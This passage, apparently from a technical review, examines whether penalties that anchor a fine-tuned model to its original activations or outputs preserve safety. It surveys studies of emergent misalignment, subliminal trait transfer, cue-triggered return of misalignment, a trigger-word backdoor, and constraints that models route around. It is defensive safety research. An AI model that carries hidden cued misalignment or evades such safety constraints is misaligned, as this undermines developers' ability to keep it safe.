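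Compression can also restore some of the safety a model lost in fine-tuning, if the developer chooses the activations for that purpose. Fine-tuning blurs the separation between activations on which safe behaviour depends. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a way to recover this separation during quantization by learning parameters for each layer that selectively constrain the activations. The calibration step then repairs the fine-tuned model instead of only copying it.

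To test whether refusals survive a match on ordinary text, a researcher would have to calibrate without any safety prompts and then compare the answers prompt by prompt. The overall refusal rate can stay the same when individual answers change, for example if compression turns five refusals of harmful requests into compliance and five compliant answers into refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compares answers prompt by prompt on 1,894 prompts from five benchmarks, including 450 that test whether the compressed model refuses safe requests. However, it compresses the attention vectors that a model stores for earlier tokens, not the weights, so this comparison still has to be made for weights fitted to calibration texts.

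## Whether a changed disposition shows on unrelated prompts

Matching a model's original activations on ordinary text can resist a change in disposition only if the change affects its activations on that text. Researchers have found that narrow fine-tuning often shifts a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training data, but the new behaviour appears mostly on prompts that resemble that data.

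### Traces in ordinary web text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with the models they started from. Most had learned false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Others had learned to give harmful advice, to hide a secret word in a guessing game or, in one case, to express a love of cats. The researchers ran both versions of each model on 10,000 samples of web text and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens. At each position, they averaged the difference between the two versions across the samples, which leaves only the part of the shift common to all texts.

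The researchers interpreted this average shift in two ways. First, they used Patchscope, which inserts the shift into a short prompt that leads the model to output related tokens. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens concerned the subject of the fine-tuning. Second, they added a multiple of the shift to the model's activations while it wrote. A model trained on risky financial advice, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, then promoted high-growth stocks.

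An agent built on GPT-5 used these activation results to work out what each model had learned. With five test prompts of its own, it identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 test prompts but no activation results did so for 39%. Traces of what a model had learned extended well beyond the first five tokens, although later positions generally carried less information.

Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples share a subject, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the activations along the shift with the original model's. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models, while loss on web text fell in two. The shift had therefore changed those two models' outputs on web text, making their predictions worse, so an output anchor on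 the same text would also penalize it.

The trace is better evidence of what a model trained on than of how its dispositions changed. Six of the models had learned to give harmful advice in a narrow area and had become generally misaligned. From the activation results alone, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or abnormal behaviour in only three of them. For the medical assistant, a shift towards medical vocabulary would show up clearly in the trace, but that shift wouldn't indicate whether refusals had weakened.

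Mixing other data into the fine-tuning set weakens the trace. Minder and colleagues added between 4,000 and 80,000 web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even the smallest addition weakened the trace substantially, and with 40,000 web texts the agent no longer reliably identified the subject. The mixing also made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well, but this loss was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, which learned the facts yet showed little readable trace on unrelated text. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and more realistic training on a single domain left a partial one. An anchor on ordinary text would therefore have the most change to counteract in very narrow fine-tuning, and less when the developer has already varied the data.

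### Learning a trait from numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a stronger reason to expect changes to spread. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to love owls. The teacher then continued sequences of random numbers, and the researchers removed any answers that referred to the trait. They fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. The student was more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights.

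Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single training step, which *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) restates. It concerns a teacher whose weights have moved a small distance $\Delta_T$ from a shared starting point $\theta_0$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs, on any chosen inputs, with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs on those inputs have changed by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by

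$$\Delta_S=\eta J^\top J\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T^\top\Delta_S=\eta\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs, and it points at least partly in the same direction whenever the teacher's change affects the teacher's outputs on those inputs. If the teacher took a gradient step that reduced some loss, such as the loss on statements of love for owls, then to first order the student's step cannot increase that loss.

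The same algebra applies to an anchor, with the reference model as the teacher and the model in training as a student whose weights have drifted from the reference by $D$. One step on the squared-distance penalty changes the weights by $-\eta J^\top JD$, which points at least partly back towards the reference whenever the drift changes the outputs or activations being compared on the anchor prompts. For small changes, this also holds for KL divergence. The theorem therefore supports output anchors as much as activation anchors.

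But a model can move closer to the reference overall without recovering a particular disposition. Suppose medical fine-tuning raised two weights by 1 each. The first change improved medical answers and the second weakened refusals. The penalty compares only $2w_1-w_2$ on the anchor prompts, which fine-tuning raised by 1. A penalty step of size 0.1 lowers the first weight by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.1. The squared distance from the reference falls from 2 to 1.85, but refusals weaken further.

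The theorem also doesn't cover later steps, when the derivatives have changed. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) offers evidence that the alignment can persist, but in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, examined language models. They scored each training example by how much more probable the biased system prompt made it than neutral prompts did. The score correlated only weakly with the effect of a single training step (0.05 to 0.27), but the weak signals added up over many steps. When they grouped examples by score and trained for 200 steps, the groups' average scores correlated with the accumulated drift at 0.77 to 0.85.

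How much the student learns also depends on how many numbers it has to match. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) finds that the alignment weakens when a network has far fewer matched outputs than internal features. Matching the features would transfer more in such a network. A language model has tens of thousands of outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary, which is usually many more than the number of values in its final hidden state. Activation anchors therefore gain little advantage from this effect at the last layer.

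### The trait shows while the model handles numbers

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found the trait in the student's activations on prompts unrelated to animals. They measured how fine-tuning shifted the residual stream on number prompts and compared this shift with the one caused by the teacher's system prompt. The two shifts became steadily more aligned during training. For students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, the cosine similarity between the shifts stayed at about 0.1.

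This shift also drove the student's answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues replaced the student's component along the shift with the reference model's, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared. Adding the shift to the original model produced the trait without any fine-tuning. An activation anchor on number prompts would therefore have penalized a change that affects answers on a different subject, as supporters of anchoring hope.

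Output anchors also work here. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) added a KL penalty on the fine-tuning examples, kept it at full strength for the first of three epochs, and then decreased it to zero. They trained five models on number sequences and, separately, on solutions to school mathematics problems. The data came from either a teacher with a favourite animal or, as a control, an unbiased teacher. The table shows average changes from the original models in percentage points. The animal columns give the probability that an answer opens with the target animal, averaged over training checkpoints.

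| Training | Animal, after numbers | Animal, after mathematics | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased teacher | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Biased teacher | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| Biased teacher, KL penalty | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

On average, the models learned almost as much mathematics with the penalty as without it, so slower learning doesn't explain most of the protection. Llama-3-8B is an exception, since its accuracy gain was 7.3 points smaller with the penalty. Transfer also varied widely between models. After number training, Qwen2.5-7B's animal probability rose by 9.1 points without the penalty and 0.1 with it, while Qwen2.5-1.5B hardly picked up the trait.

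Using a penalty only in the first epoch gave a better balance between mathematics performance and the unwanted trait than using a constant one, while concentrating penalties at the end did worse. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the prompts and freezing early layers, but neither worked as consistently.

Liu, Dong and colleagues used a narrower output penalty. They measured log-probabilities on a fixed set of probe answers and penalized movement beyond a tolerated range along the direction that separates biased from neutral prompts. A student trained on number sequences from a malicious teacher gave misaligned responses 29.55% of the time without the penalty and 6.45% with it. Unlike the KL penalty, this one requires the developer to know which trait to look for.

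### A shared system prompt can explain the spread

The training and test prompts in subliminal learning may have more in common than their subjects suggest, so it may not be a case of a change spreading to unrelated prompts. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the system prompt between training and testing. They fine-tuned a student, Qwen2.5-7B, on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, and measured how often the student's answers to questions about its preferences contained "wolf".

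| System prompt in training (LoRA rank) | Test: Qwen prompt | Test: none | Test: ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default (32) | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." (8) | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

Without a system prompt, the rate was about 13% in both cases, compared with a reported baseline of 8.9%. The trait appeared strongly only when the test repeated the training prompt.

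Nief and colleagues then switched the LoRA corrections on and off at individual token positions. Applying them only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles, while applying them everywhere else produced very little. When they trained with an empty system prompt, the effect came instead from corrections at the formatting tokens that mark each speaker's turn.

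The animal questions were therefore partly cued prompts. Their subject was new, but they began with the same tokens as the training data. Those tokens would appear in an anchor set with the same chat formatting, but not in one made of plain web text. Activation changes may still appear on a wider range of text than the behaviour does. Minder and colleagues' agent identified a cat-loving Qwen model, also trained on numbers, from activation shifts on plain web text. This is one model from a different training run, but it suggests that an activation anchor could sometimes resist a trait even if the behaviour never appears on the anchor text.

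The effect also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, and only with optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient, such as Adam. Plain gradient descent, the method the one-step theorem describes, failed to produce the shift because a few very large gradients outweighed the consistent signal. The effect is still relevant to the many developers who use LoRA with Adam, but it's weak evidence that fine-tuning in general spreads traits.

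### Misalignment fades with distance

The behaviour of emergently misaligned models gives more direct evidence that changes stay local. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad medical, financial or sports advice, using 12 combinations of model and dataset. They tested the models on 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. For each prompt, they measured the cosine distance between the original model's activations and its average activations on the training prompts. A language model scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

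The fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts further from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The correlation was −0.07 for the original models, so the prompts themselves don't explain the pattern. Harmfulness also had no consistent relation to distance when a simple system prompt told the model to be evil. Emergent misalignment therefore weakens on prompts that the original model already represents as different from the training data, rather than being a uniform switch to an evil character.

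The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. If the relation is linear and the noise independent, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual prompts would produce one of −0.73 across groups of 20. They also chose the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, though the pattern held across many layers. In three of the four datasets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which may make harmful answers more likely. This confound was weak for insecure code.

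A model can also respond differently to very similar prompts. Appending random tokens to a question changed the average harmfulness score by 52 to 74 points in four models, and distance did not predict these changes. Matching the reference model on one wording of a prompt therefore does not guarantee a match on another wording with the same meaning.

The format of the training data mattered as much as its subject. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In one Olmo model, the internal changes from training on medical and financial advice had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%, while removing the medical-advice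 direction lowered it to 1.30%. A penalty along a single misalignment direction may therefore fail, or even increase misalignment, if the direction comes from another dataset.

These results mean that an output anchor on ordinary prompts has less changed behaviour to penalize the further those prompts are from the new data. Li, Dai and colleagues didn't measure how activation drift changes with distance, so an activation anchor might still have drift to penalize on distant prompts.

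### Cues that bring misalignment back

A model can pass tests on distant prompts because a repair has confined its misalignment to certain contexts. Besides the data mixing described earlier, Dubiński and colleagues studied two other repairs. One follows the harmful training with benign training. The other, inoculation prompting, uses a system prompt during training that makes the harmful behaviour acceptable, and the developer removes the prompt afterwards. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions.

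| Training | Model | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | At most about 2 | 31.2 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Statement about preparing class materials | Near 0 | 7.1 |
| Facts matching Hitler's biography, with inoculation | GPT-4.1 | The inoculation prompt | 6 | 13 |

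The size of the effect varies widely. Further training on helpful chats nearly eliminated the problem, even with the cue, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching requests showed 0.3% misalignment with the cue that produced 7.1% in GPT-4.1. The effect was larger when the inoculated Hitler models were asked for their names. Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so without the inoculation prompt, but did so in nearly all their answers when it was restored. In some of them, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the name back, although it means the opposite of the inoculation prompt.

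Some of this may come from training models on answers they wouldn't have written themselves. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with a prompt asking for obviously wrong trivia answers. Repeating the prompt later produced 21.6% misaligned answers when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, harmless or opposite versions of the prompt no longer triggered any misalignment.

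How effectively a prompt cues a trained disposition seems to depend more on the model's activations than on the prompt's wording. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of harmful advice, always with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Because the training prompt describes the assistant as malicious, some of the increase may come from the prompt alone.

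Kwon and colleagues then tried various other system prompts. For each, they compared the activations just before the model's reply with the average activations on the training examples. This similarity correlated with the rate of misaligned answers at 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger. The correlations for text similarity between prompts were lower, at 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, inoculation suppressed a habit of writing in capital letters. Activation similarity correlated with the habit's return at 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity had a weak negative correlation. These correlations come from one model family and don't show that similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

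### What an anchor on ordinary prompts could reach

Let $\delta(x)$ be the drift in activations on prompt $x$, and $\bar\delta$ its average over ordinary prompts. The average squared drift, which an activation anchor on those prompts penalizes, splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta(x)\|^2=\|\bar\delta\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta(x)-\bar\delta\|^2 .$$

One part of the change in activations is the constant shift that Minder and colleagues measured. It appears on every prompt, so even a small set of anchor prompts can resist it. The other part varies from prompt to prompt, and the anchor resists it only to the extent that it appears on the sample prompts.

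Suppose medical fine-tuning adds a vector of length 10 to the activations on case notes, and three tenths of that vector on ordinary prompts. If the penalty is the squared length of the shift on ordinary prompts, it is $3^2=9$. Training can reduce this by learning something better for the medical task, or by adding the vector only on case notes. If the shift on ordinary prompts falls to a hundredth of the vector, a length of 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.01 while case notes still receive the full shift. Mixing in benign data led to this kind of separation in Dubiński and colleagues' models, at least in their behaviour. Finding out whether an internal penalty does the same requires experiments that train models under one.

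Matching on ordinary text has a reasonable chance of helping on unrelated prompts, because narrow fine-tuning often shifts activations there by a constant amount, and a KL penalty on number prompts can protect answers about animals. The experiments on subliminal learning and web-text traces give no clear reason to match activations rather than outputs. For new prompts of the same kind as the anchor prompts, Li, Dai and colleagues' results suggest that matching protects when the anchors are close to the data that causes the harm, but the effect of appended tokens shows that this protection could be uneven. Ordinary anchors protect least on prompts that contain a cue, because the cue can bring back misalignment that is almost absent from the anchor prompts. The obvious remedy is to include likely cues among the anchors, but the developer would have to guess them, and Kwon and colleagues' results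 suggest that wording alone is a poor guide.

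## Cases where the constraint holds and the behaviour still changes

A model can lose a disposition while its activations stay within a penalty's limits. Lu and colleagues saw harmful behaviour return while overall drift stayed constant, and another group saw misalignment return while a penalty on selected features stayed near zero. Both constraints left much of the model's internal state free to change, so the results are stronger evidence against partial constraints than against matching all activations.

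### More harm at constant drift

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples while penalizing the L2 distance between its activations and the reference model's at all layers. They gave the model 1,000 unseen harmful requests and counted the answers that a moderation model classed as harmful. Between steps 120 and 480 of training, activation drift stayed at about 35, but the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Llama-3.1-8B drifted further when they trained it on 500 harmless sentiment-classification examples without a penalty. Drift is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has become unsafe.

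The drift figure is an average over layers, and the paper doesn't specify which prompts or token positions it covers. If those prompts were mostly harmless, activations on harmful requests could have moved much further while the average barely changed. Even if they were all harmful requests, the drift could change direction while its length stayed the same. Suppose the drift vector has length 35 and a component of 5 along the direction that weakens refusal. That component can grow to 20 without changing the total length if the rest of the vector shrinks from 34.6 to 28.7.

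The penalty applied to every coordinate, but drift settled well above zero, so training held the size of the drift steady and left its direction free to change. Lu and colleagues compare this run only with harmless training, so it is unclear how much the penalty slowed the damage.

A limit on the weights failed in a similar way. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance between the trained and original weights fell from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Harmless training moved the weights farther, by more than 2.

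### Many routes to the same behaviour

Lu and colleagues attribute these failures to redundancy. A large model has far more weights than it needs for any one behaviour, so many different weight settings produce harmful answers. If a constraint blocks some of these settings, training can still reach others.

One experiment restricted the update to each weight matrix to a single random input direction, and was repeated with eight different random choices. The rate of harmful answers exceeded 65% every time. The update is $\Delta W = b\,a^\top$, where $a$ is random and fixed and training adjusts only $b$. If $G$ is the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to $W$, the gradient with respect to $b$ is $Ga$. This is zero only if $a$ lies in the null space of $G$, which almost never happens for a random vector, so some $b$ lowers the loss at least slightly. In the experiment the loss fell far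 enough to restore harmful behaviour, though the algebra doesn't guarantee this.

The eight updates were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities below 0.01, and Lu and colleagues conclude that they are independent routes. But for two such updates,

$$\cos(\Delta W_1,\Delta W_2)=\cos(a_1,a_2)\,\cos(b_1,b_2),$$

and random choices of $a$ make the first factor tiny whatever the values of $b$. On an input $h$, each update adds $b\,(a^\top h)$ to the layer's output. Eight updates with the same $b$ would all push the activations along the same line, and an activation anchor on harmful requests would penalize every one of them. The experiment is good evidence of redundancy in the weights, which undermines limits on weight distance. It is much weaker evidence of redundancy in the activations.

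### Anchoring only the final hidden state

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose matching only the final hidden state at the last token of each anchor prompt and leaving the intermediate layers unconstrained. They reason that any computation that produces a harmful answer has to pass through this vector.

Their main experiments mixed 10% harmful examples into the data for four ordinary tasks: sentiment, news topics, mathematics and general instructions. The table shows percentages averaged over the four tasks.

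| Defence | What it does | Harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.70 | 78.07 |
| Vaccine | Trains the model beforehand to withstand shifts in activations | 62.53 | 73.34 |
| Booster | Weakens learning along harmful gradient directions | 62.33 | 73.66 |
| Lisa | Limits the distance between weights | 52.45 | 73.50 |
| DeepAlign | Holds the probabilities of the first few reply tokens close to the original | 25.10 | 76.04 |
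| Final-state anchor | Matches the final hidden state on eight harmful requests | 5.68 | 78.17 |

The final-state anchor prevented most of the harm without reducing the average task score. On the sentiment task it stayed effective for 50 epochs, whereas with the other defences harmful answers rose above 30% within ten. It also worked on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-1.1-7B. Lu and colleagues mention LDIFS as a related defence but did not include it in the comparison.

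Even a single anchor reduced harmful answers from 67.8% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues suggest that holding the activations for one harmful request in place should also hold those for nearby requests. In the final hidden state, unseen harmful requests lay at an average squared distance of 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless prompts. However, the harmless prompts were all sentiment-classification tasks, so part of the gap may come from their format. A better comparison would use harmless questions worded like the harmful ones.

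Moving the anchor to an earlier layer made it ineffective. The rate of harmful answers was 76.8% with the anchor at layer 2 and fell gradually to 55.9% at layer 30, then dropped to 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer. Lu and colleagues suggest that the layers after the anchor rebuild the harmful answer. The choice of token position may also matter, because with only the last token matched at layer 30, the remaining layers can still draw changed information from earlier tokens. The paper doesn't report adjusting $\lambda$ for each layer, and activations differ in size between layers, so the penalty may have been weaker at some layers.

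In one test, Lu and colleagues trained the model to refuse harmful requests unless a particular trigger word followed. Without a defence, it gave harmful answers to 3.2% of requests without the trigger and 65.7% of requests with it. With the final-state anchor, the figures were 1.8% and 4.7%, even though none of the anchors contained the trigger. This is evidence against the sceptics' prediction that training can add a cued behaviour without disturbing the anchors. Perhaps the model first becomes more willing to answer harmful requests in general and only later learns to restrict this to the trigger. The anchor would then penalize the first stage and prevent the second. They didn't test this explanation.

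All of these tests used prompts of the same kind as the sample prompts. Even the triggered requests differed only by one added word, so they were a much easier test than a harmful request written as a case note.

The remedy is also close to an output anchor, because a KL penalty on the first reply token for the same eight requests would have almost the same target. Lu and colleagues didn't try this penalty. DeepAlign constrains outputs, but on the fine-tuning examples, so its worse result may come from the choice of prompts. Their study is therefore stronger evidence for anchoring on harmful requests than for matching activations instead of outputs.

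### Blocking twenty features

A narrower constraint can work well for a while and then fail. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by restraining 20 of the about 131,000 features in a sparse autoencoder trained on layer-20 activations. They chose the features by comparing the original model with a copy made misaligned by training on bad financial advice. They kept features that could cause misalignment in the original model when pushed one way and reduce it in the misaligned copy when pushed the other way.

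Let $z_k$ be the strength of feature $k$ at a token in the model being trained, and $z_k^0$ its strength in the reference model. Misalignment strengthens the features in a set $K^+$ and weakens those in a set $K^-$. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^0)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^0-z_k)^2\Big],$$

averaged over the answer tokens in the fine-tuning examples. Features can move freely in the direction away from misalignment.

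After one epoch of training on bad financial advice without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to 29 general prompts were misaligned, compared with none for the original model. A penalty weight of 1,000 reduced this to 21%. A weight of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other training data, including bad health and legal advice and insecure code. Averaged over six domains, a weight of 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93%, with 4% less in-domain learning and 2.7 percentage points more incoherent answers. The largest reported reduction for the method is about 98%, with a larger set of features.

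These results favour internal constraints. Ustaomeroglu and Qu computed the penalty only on narrow training examples, yet it protected behaviour on unrelated prompts. It also reduced misalignment more than a KL penalty did at similar levels of in-domain learning, across eight KL weights. But they needed a misaligned model to find the right features, and neither a KL penalty nor an ordinary activation anchor uses that information. Penalizing 20 random features instead had no effect, and penalizing the 20 that had changed most gave only partial protection.

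### How the misalignment returned

With longer training, the misalignment came back. After two epochs with a penalty weight of 3,000, about 32% of answers to the general prompts were misaligned, although the penalty had stayed near zero throughout. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations.

What the features represent might have changed during training. The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the layer-20 activations well, which is evidence against this but doesn't rule it out.

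Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether misalignment returned because the layers after layer 20 had learned to produce misaligned answers from activations that looked acceptable at layer 20. They froze all the later layers and trained only the earlier ones. Misalignment still returned, so changes in the later layers were not necessary for it.

They favour the explanation that the earlier layers learned to carry the misalignment along other directions at layer 20. When they repeated their search on the model in which misalignment had returned, they found further features that could control it. On their measure of how strongly a feature can cause and reverse misalignment, the new features averaged 14 points, compared with 24 for the original 20 features. Penalizing a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment lower during longer training but only partly restored the protection.

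Replacing the model's entire layer-20 vector at each generated token with the reference model's vector reduced misaligned answers to 0%, with no incoherent answers and only 2% refusals. The signal that caused misalignment was therefore already present in the layer-20 activations, but the 20 penalized features did not capture it.

Alternatively, the original features may have become active again on the general prompts. The near-zero penalty doesn't exclude this, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured it on the financial training examples. Their second search, which used general prompts and found new features, makes this less likely, but measuring the original 20 features on the test prompts would be a more direct check. It would show whether the behaviour arose without those features or the constraint on them failed to hold beyond the training examples.

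Ustaomeroglu and Qu obtained much weaker results when they moved their method to the final layer, the only layer where Lu and colleagues' anchor worked. The two constraints are very different, since theirs covers a few features on training examples and the anchor covers a whole vector on harmful requests. At the final layer, they also had to use an autoencoder built for a different version of the model, which may have weakened the result.

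### Penalties on a single direction

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward a model for becoming harmful, so a narrow constraint might last longer there. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tested one on 6,659 reasoning problems mixed with 10,000 general conversations. At each layer, they subtracted the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives the refusal direction $r_\ell$. Their penalty is

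$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big|\,r_\ell^\top\big(h_{\theta,\ell,t}-h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}\big)\big|,$$

summed over all layers and answer tokens in the training data. It fixes one number per layer and token and leaves everything perpendicular to the refusal direction free.

Du and colleagues applied either a mild penalty throughout training or a strong one at the start, followed by ordinary training. The table shows the average percentage of successful attacks across two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. An attack counts as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase.

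| Model | Original | No penalty | Mild penalty | Strong early penalty | Strong early penalty and safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.12 | 61.18 | 28.82 | 20.49 | 12.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.73 | 71.30 | 62.70 | 37.88 | 9.15 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.91 | 69.09 | 36.27 | 33.52 | 17.58 |

The penalties hardly affected reasoning scores, but their protection of refusals varied widely and was weak on Llama-3-8B. A strong penalty throughout training protected refusals better than a mild one, but the models learned less.

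Du and colleagues also recalculated the refusal direction after training and found that the penalty had kept it closer to the original. They didn't test whether the remaining damage came through other directions. Part of that damage may come from the prompts instead, since the training data contained no harmful requests and the penalty never covered the activations on them. The results of adding 1,000 safety examples fit this explanation. On Llama-2-7B, attacks succeeded 28.82% of the time with the mild penalty alone, 35.27% with the safety examples alone and 17.00% with both. But safety examples also teach refusal directly, so better coverage by the penalty can't explain all of the improvement.

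When Du and colleagues instead added 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests to Llama-2-7B's training data, the mild penalty was much less effective. Attacks succeeded 55.97% of the time with it and 67.06% without it. Training can more easily change behaviour within the same limit when the data contains examples of the behaviour the limit is meant to prevent.

Holding a single number steady can be enough to block most of a trait's transfer when the training data rewards the trait only weakly. Liu and colleagues did this in subliminal learning with a penalty on one direction in log-probabilities. The penalty may have worked because log-probabilities differ between system prompts mostly along a few dimensions. After they removed what all the prompts had in common, three dimensions accounted for 72.5% to 90.3% of the remaining variation. The penalty constrained outputs, so the result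 doesn't show that a narrow constraint on activations would also work.

### Would a full match leave fewer routes?

Supporters of activation anchors can reply that none of these experiments enforced a close match of the whole internal state. Twenty features cover at most 20 of the 4,096 dimensions at one layer, and Du and colleagues fixed one dimension per layer. Lu and colleagues' drift penalty did cover whole vectors, but it allowed a lot of movement. For scale, Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that a typical layer-20 activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a length of 14.9. If the drift of 35 is a distance per token, it is more than twice that length. But it could be a total over many tokens, or a few layers with very large activations could dominate the average. Without those details, the figure doesn't show that the penalized model was close to the reference model.

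A partial match of the activations leaves more ways for behaviour to change than a full match does. A full match fixes the model's outputs on the anchor prompts, however many redundant weights it has. Redundancy can therefore change behaviour only through the error that the penalty tolerates or on prompts outside the anchor set.

Replacing the whole layer-20 vector supports this reply, since it stopped the misalignment that had emerged despite the constraint on the 20 features. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied the reference model's activations while the model answered the test prompts, whereas an anchor has to produce that match on prompts it wasn't trained on. The later layers had also never trained under a full match at layer 20. If they had, they might have learned to produce the misalignment themselves, as the layers after Lu and colleagues' intermediate anchors apparently did. A match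 at a single intermediate layer is therefore not enough unless the developer also freezes or constrains the later layers.

The outcome also depends on how strongly the training data rewards the unwanted behaviour. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, harmful answers were part of the training target, so the training loss constantly favoured changes that got round the penalty. Emergent misalignment involves a similar pressure if, as Soligo and colleagues argue, general misalignment is easier to learn than the narrow kind. Training on medical answers written in good faith creates no such pressure against refusals. This may be why Du and colleagues' models kept much of their protection after the strong early penalty ended, whereas misalignment in Soligo and colleagues' models spread again once the penalty was gone. But the weak results on Llama-3-8B show that harmless data can still do a lot of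 damage under a narrow constraint.

None of these studies tightly penalised changes to whole activation vectors across all layers and token positions, using anchor prompts separate from the new task. Kaczér and colleagues' LDIFS penalty was the closest in form, but it was probably too weak to constrain the model. It therefore remains untested whether a full match would hold through several epochs of learning a new task, and whether it would preserve behaviour on prompts with cues that the anchors lack. Lu and colleagues' trigger test gives some reason to expect that it would preserve behaviour on such prompts, but the test matched only the final hidden state, where matching activations is nearly the same as matching outputs.

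## Which prompts to anchor on

An anchor acts only on the prompts the developer gives it. The table compares six kinds of prompt for the medical assistant.

| Anchor prompts | Changes they can catch | What they cost |
|---|---|---|
| The new task's own data | Shifts that come with the new skill and may spread to other subjects | Slower learning of the task |
| General text | Constant shifts that appear on all text | Very little, but the text has no requests or chat formatting |
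| Ordinary chat | Changes in everyday answers, including needless refusals | Writing or generating replies |
| Safety-relevant requests | Weaker refusals of similar requests | Collecting harmful requests |
| Long conversations | Changes that build up over many turns | Much more computation per prompt |
| Prompts with cues from the new data | Behaviour tied to the new subject or format | Guessing the cues, and some conflict with the task |

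### The conflict on task data

Fine-tuning already runs the model on the task data, so anchoring there requires no extra prompts, and the task data contains the inputs on which the model changes most. But a penalty on those inputs opposes the change the developer wants. In one version of Kaczér and colleagues' swapped-symbol arithmetic task, the correct answer to "4 + 2" is 8, but the reference model predicts 6. Making 8 more likely therefore lowers the task loss but raises the KL penalty. On problems with the usual meanings, the KL-penalized model scored 48.2%, compared with 37.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the penalty blocked the new behaviour rather than learning in general. An activation anchor creates the same conflict wherever changing the answer requires changing the activations.

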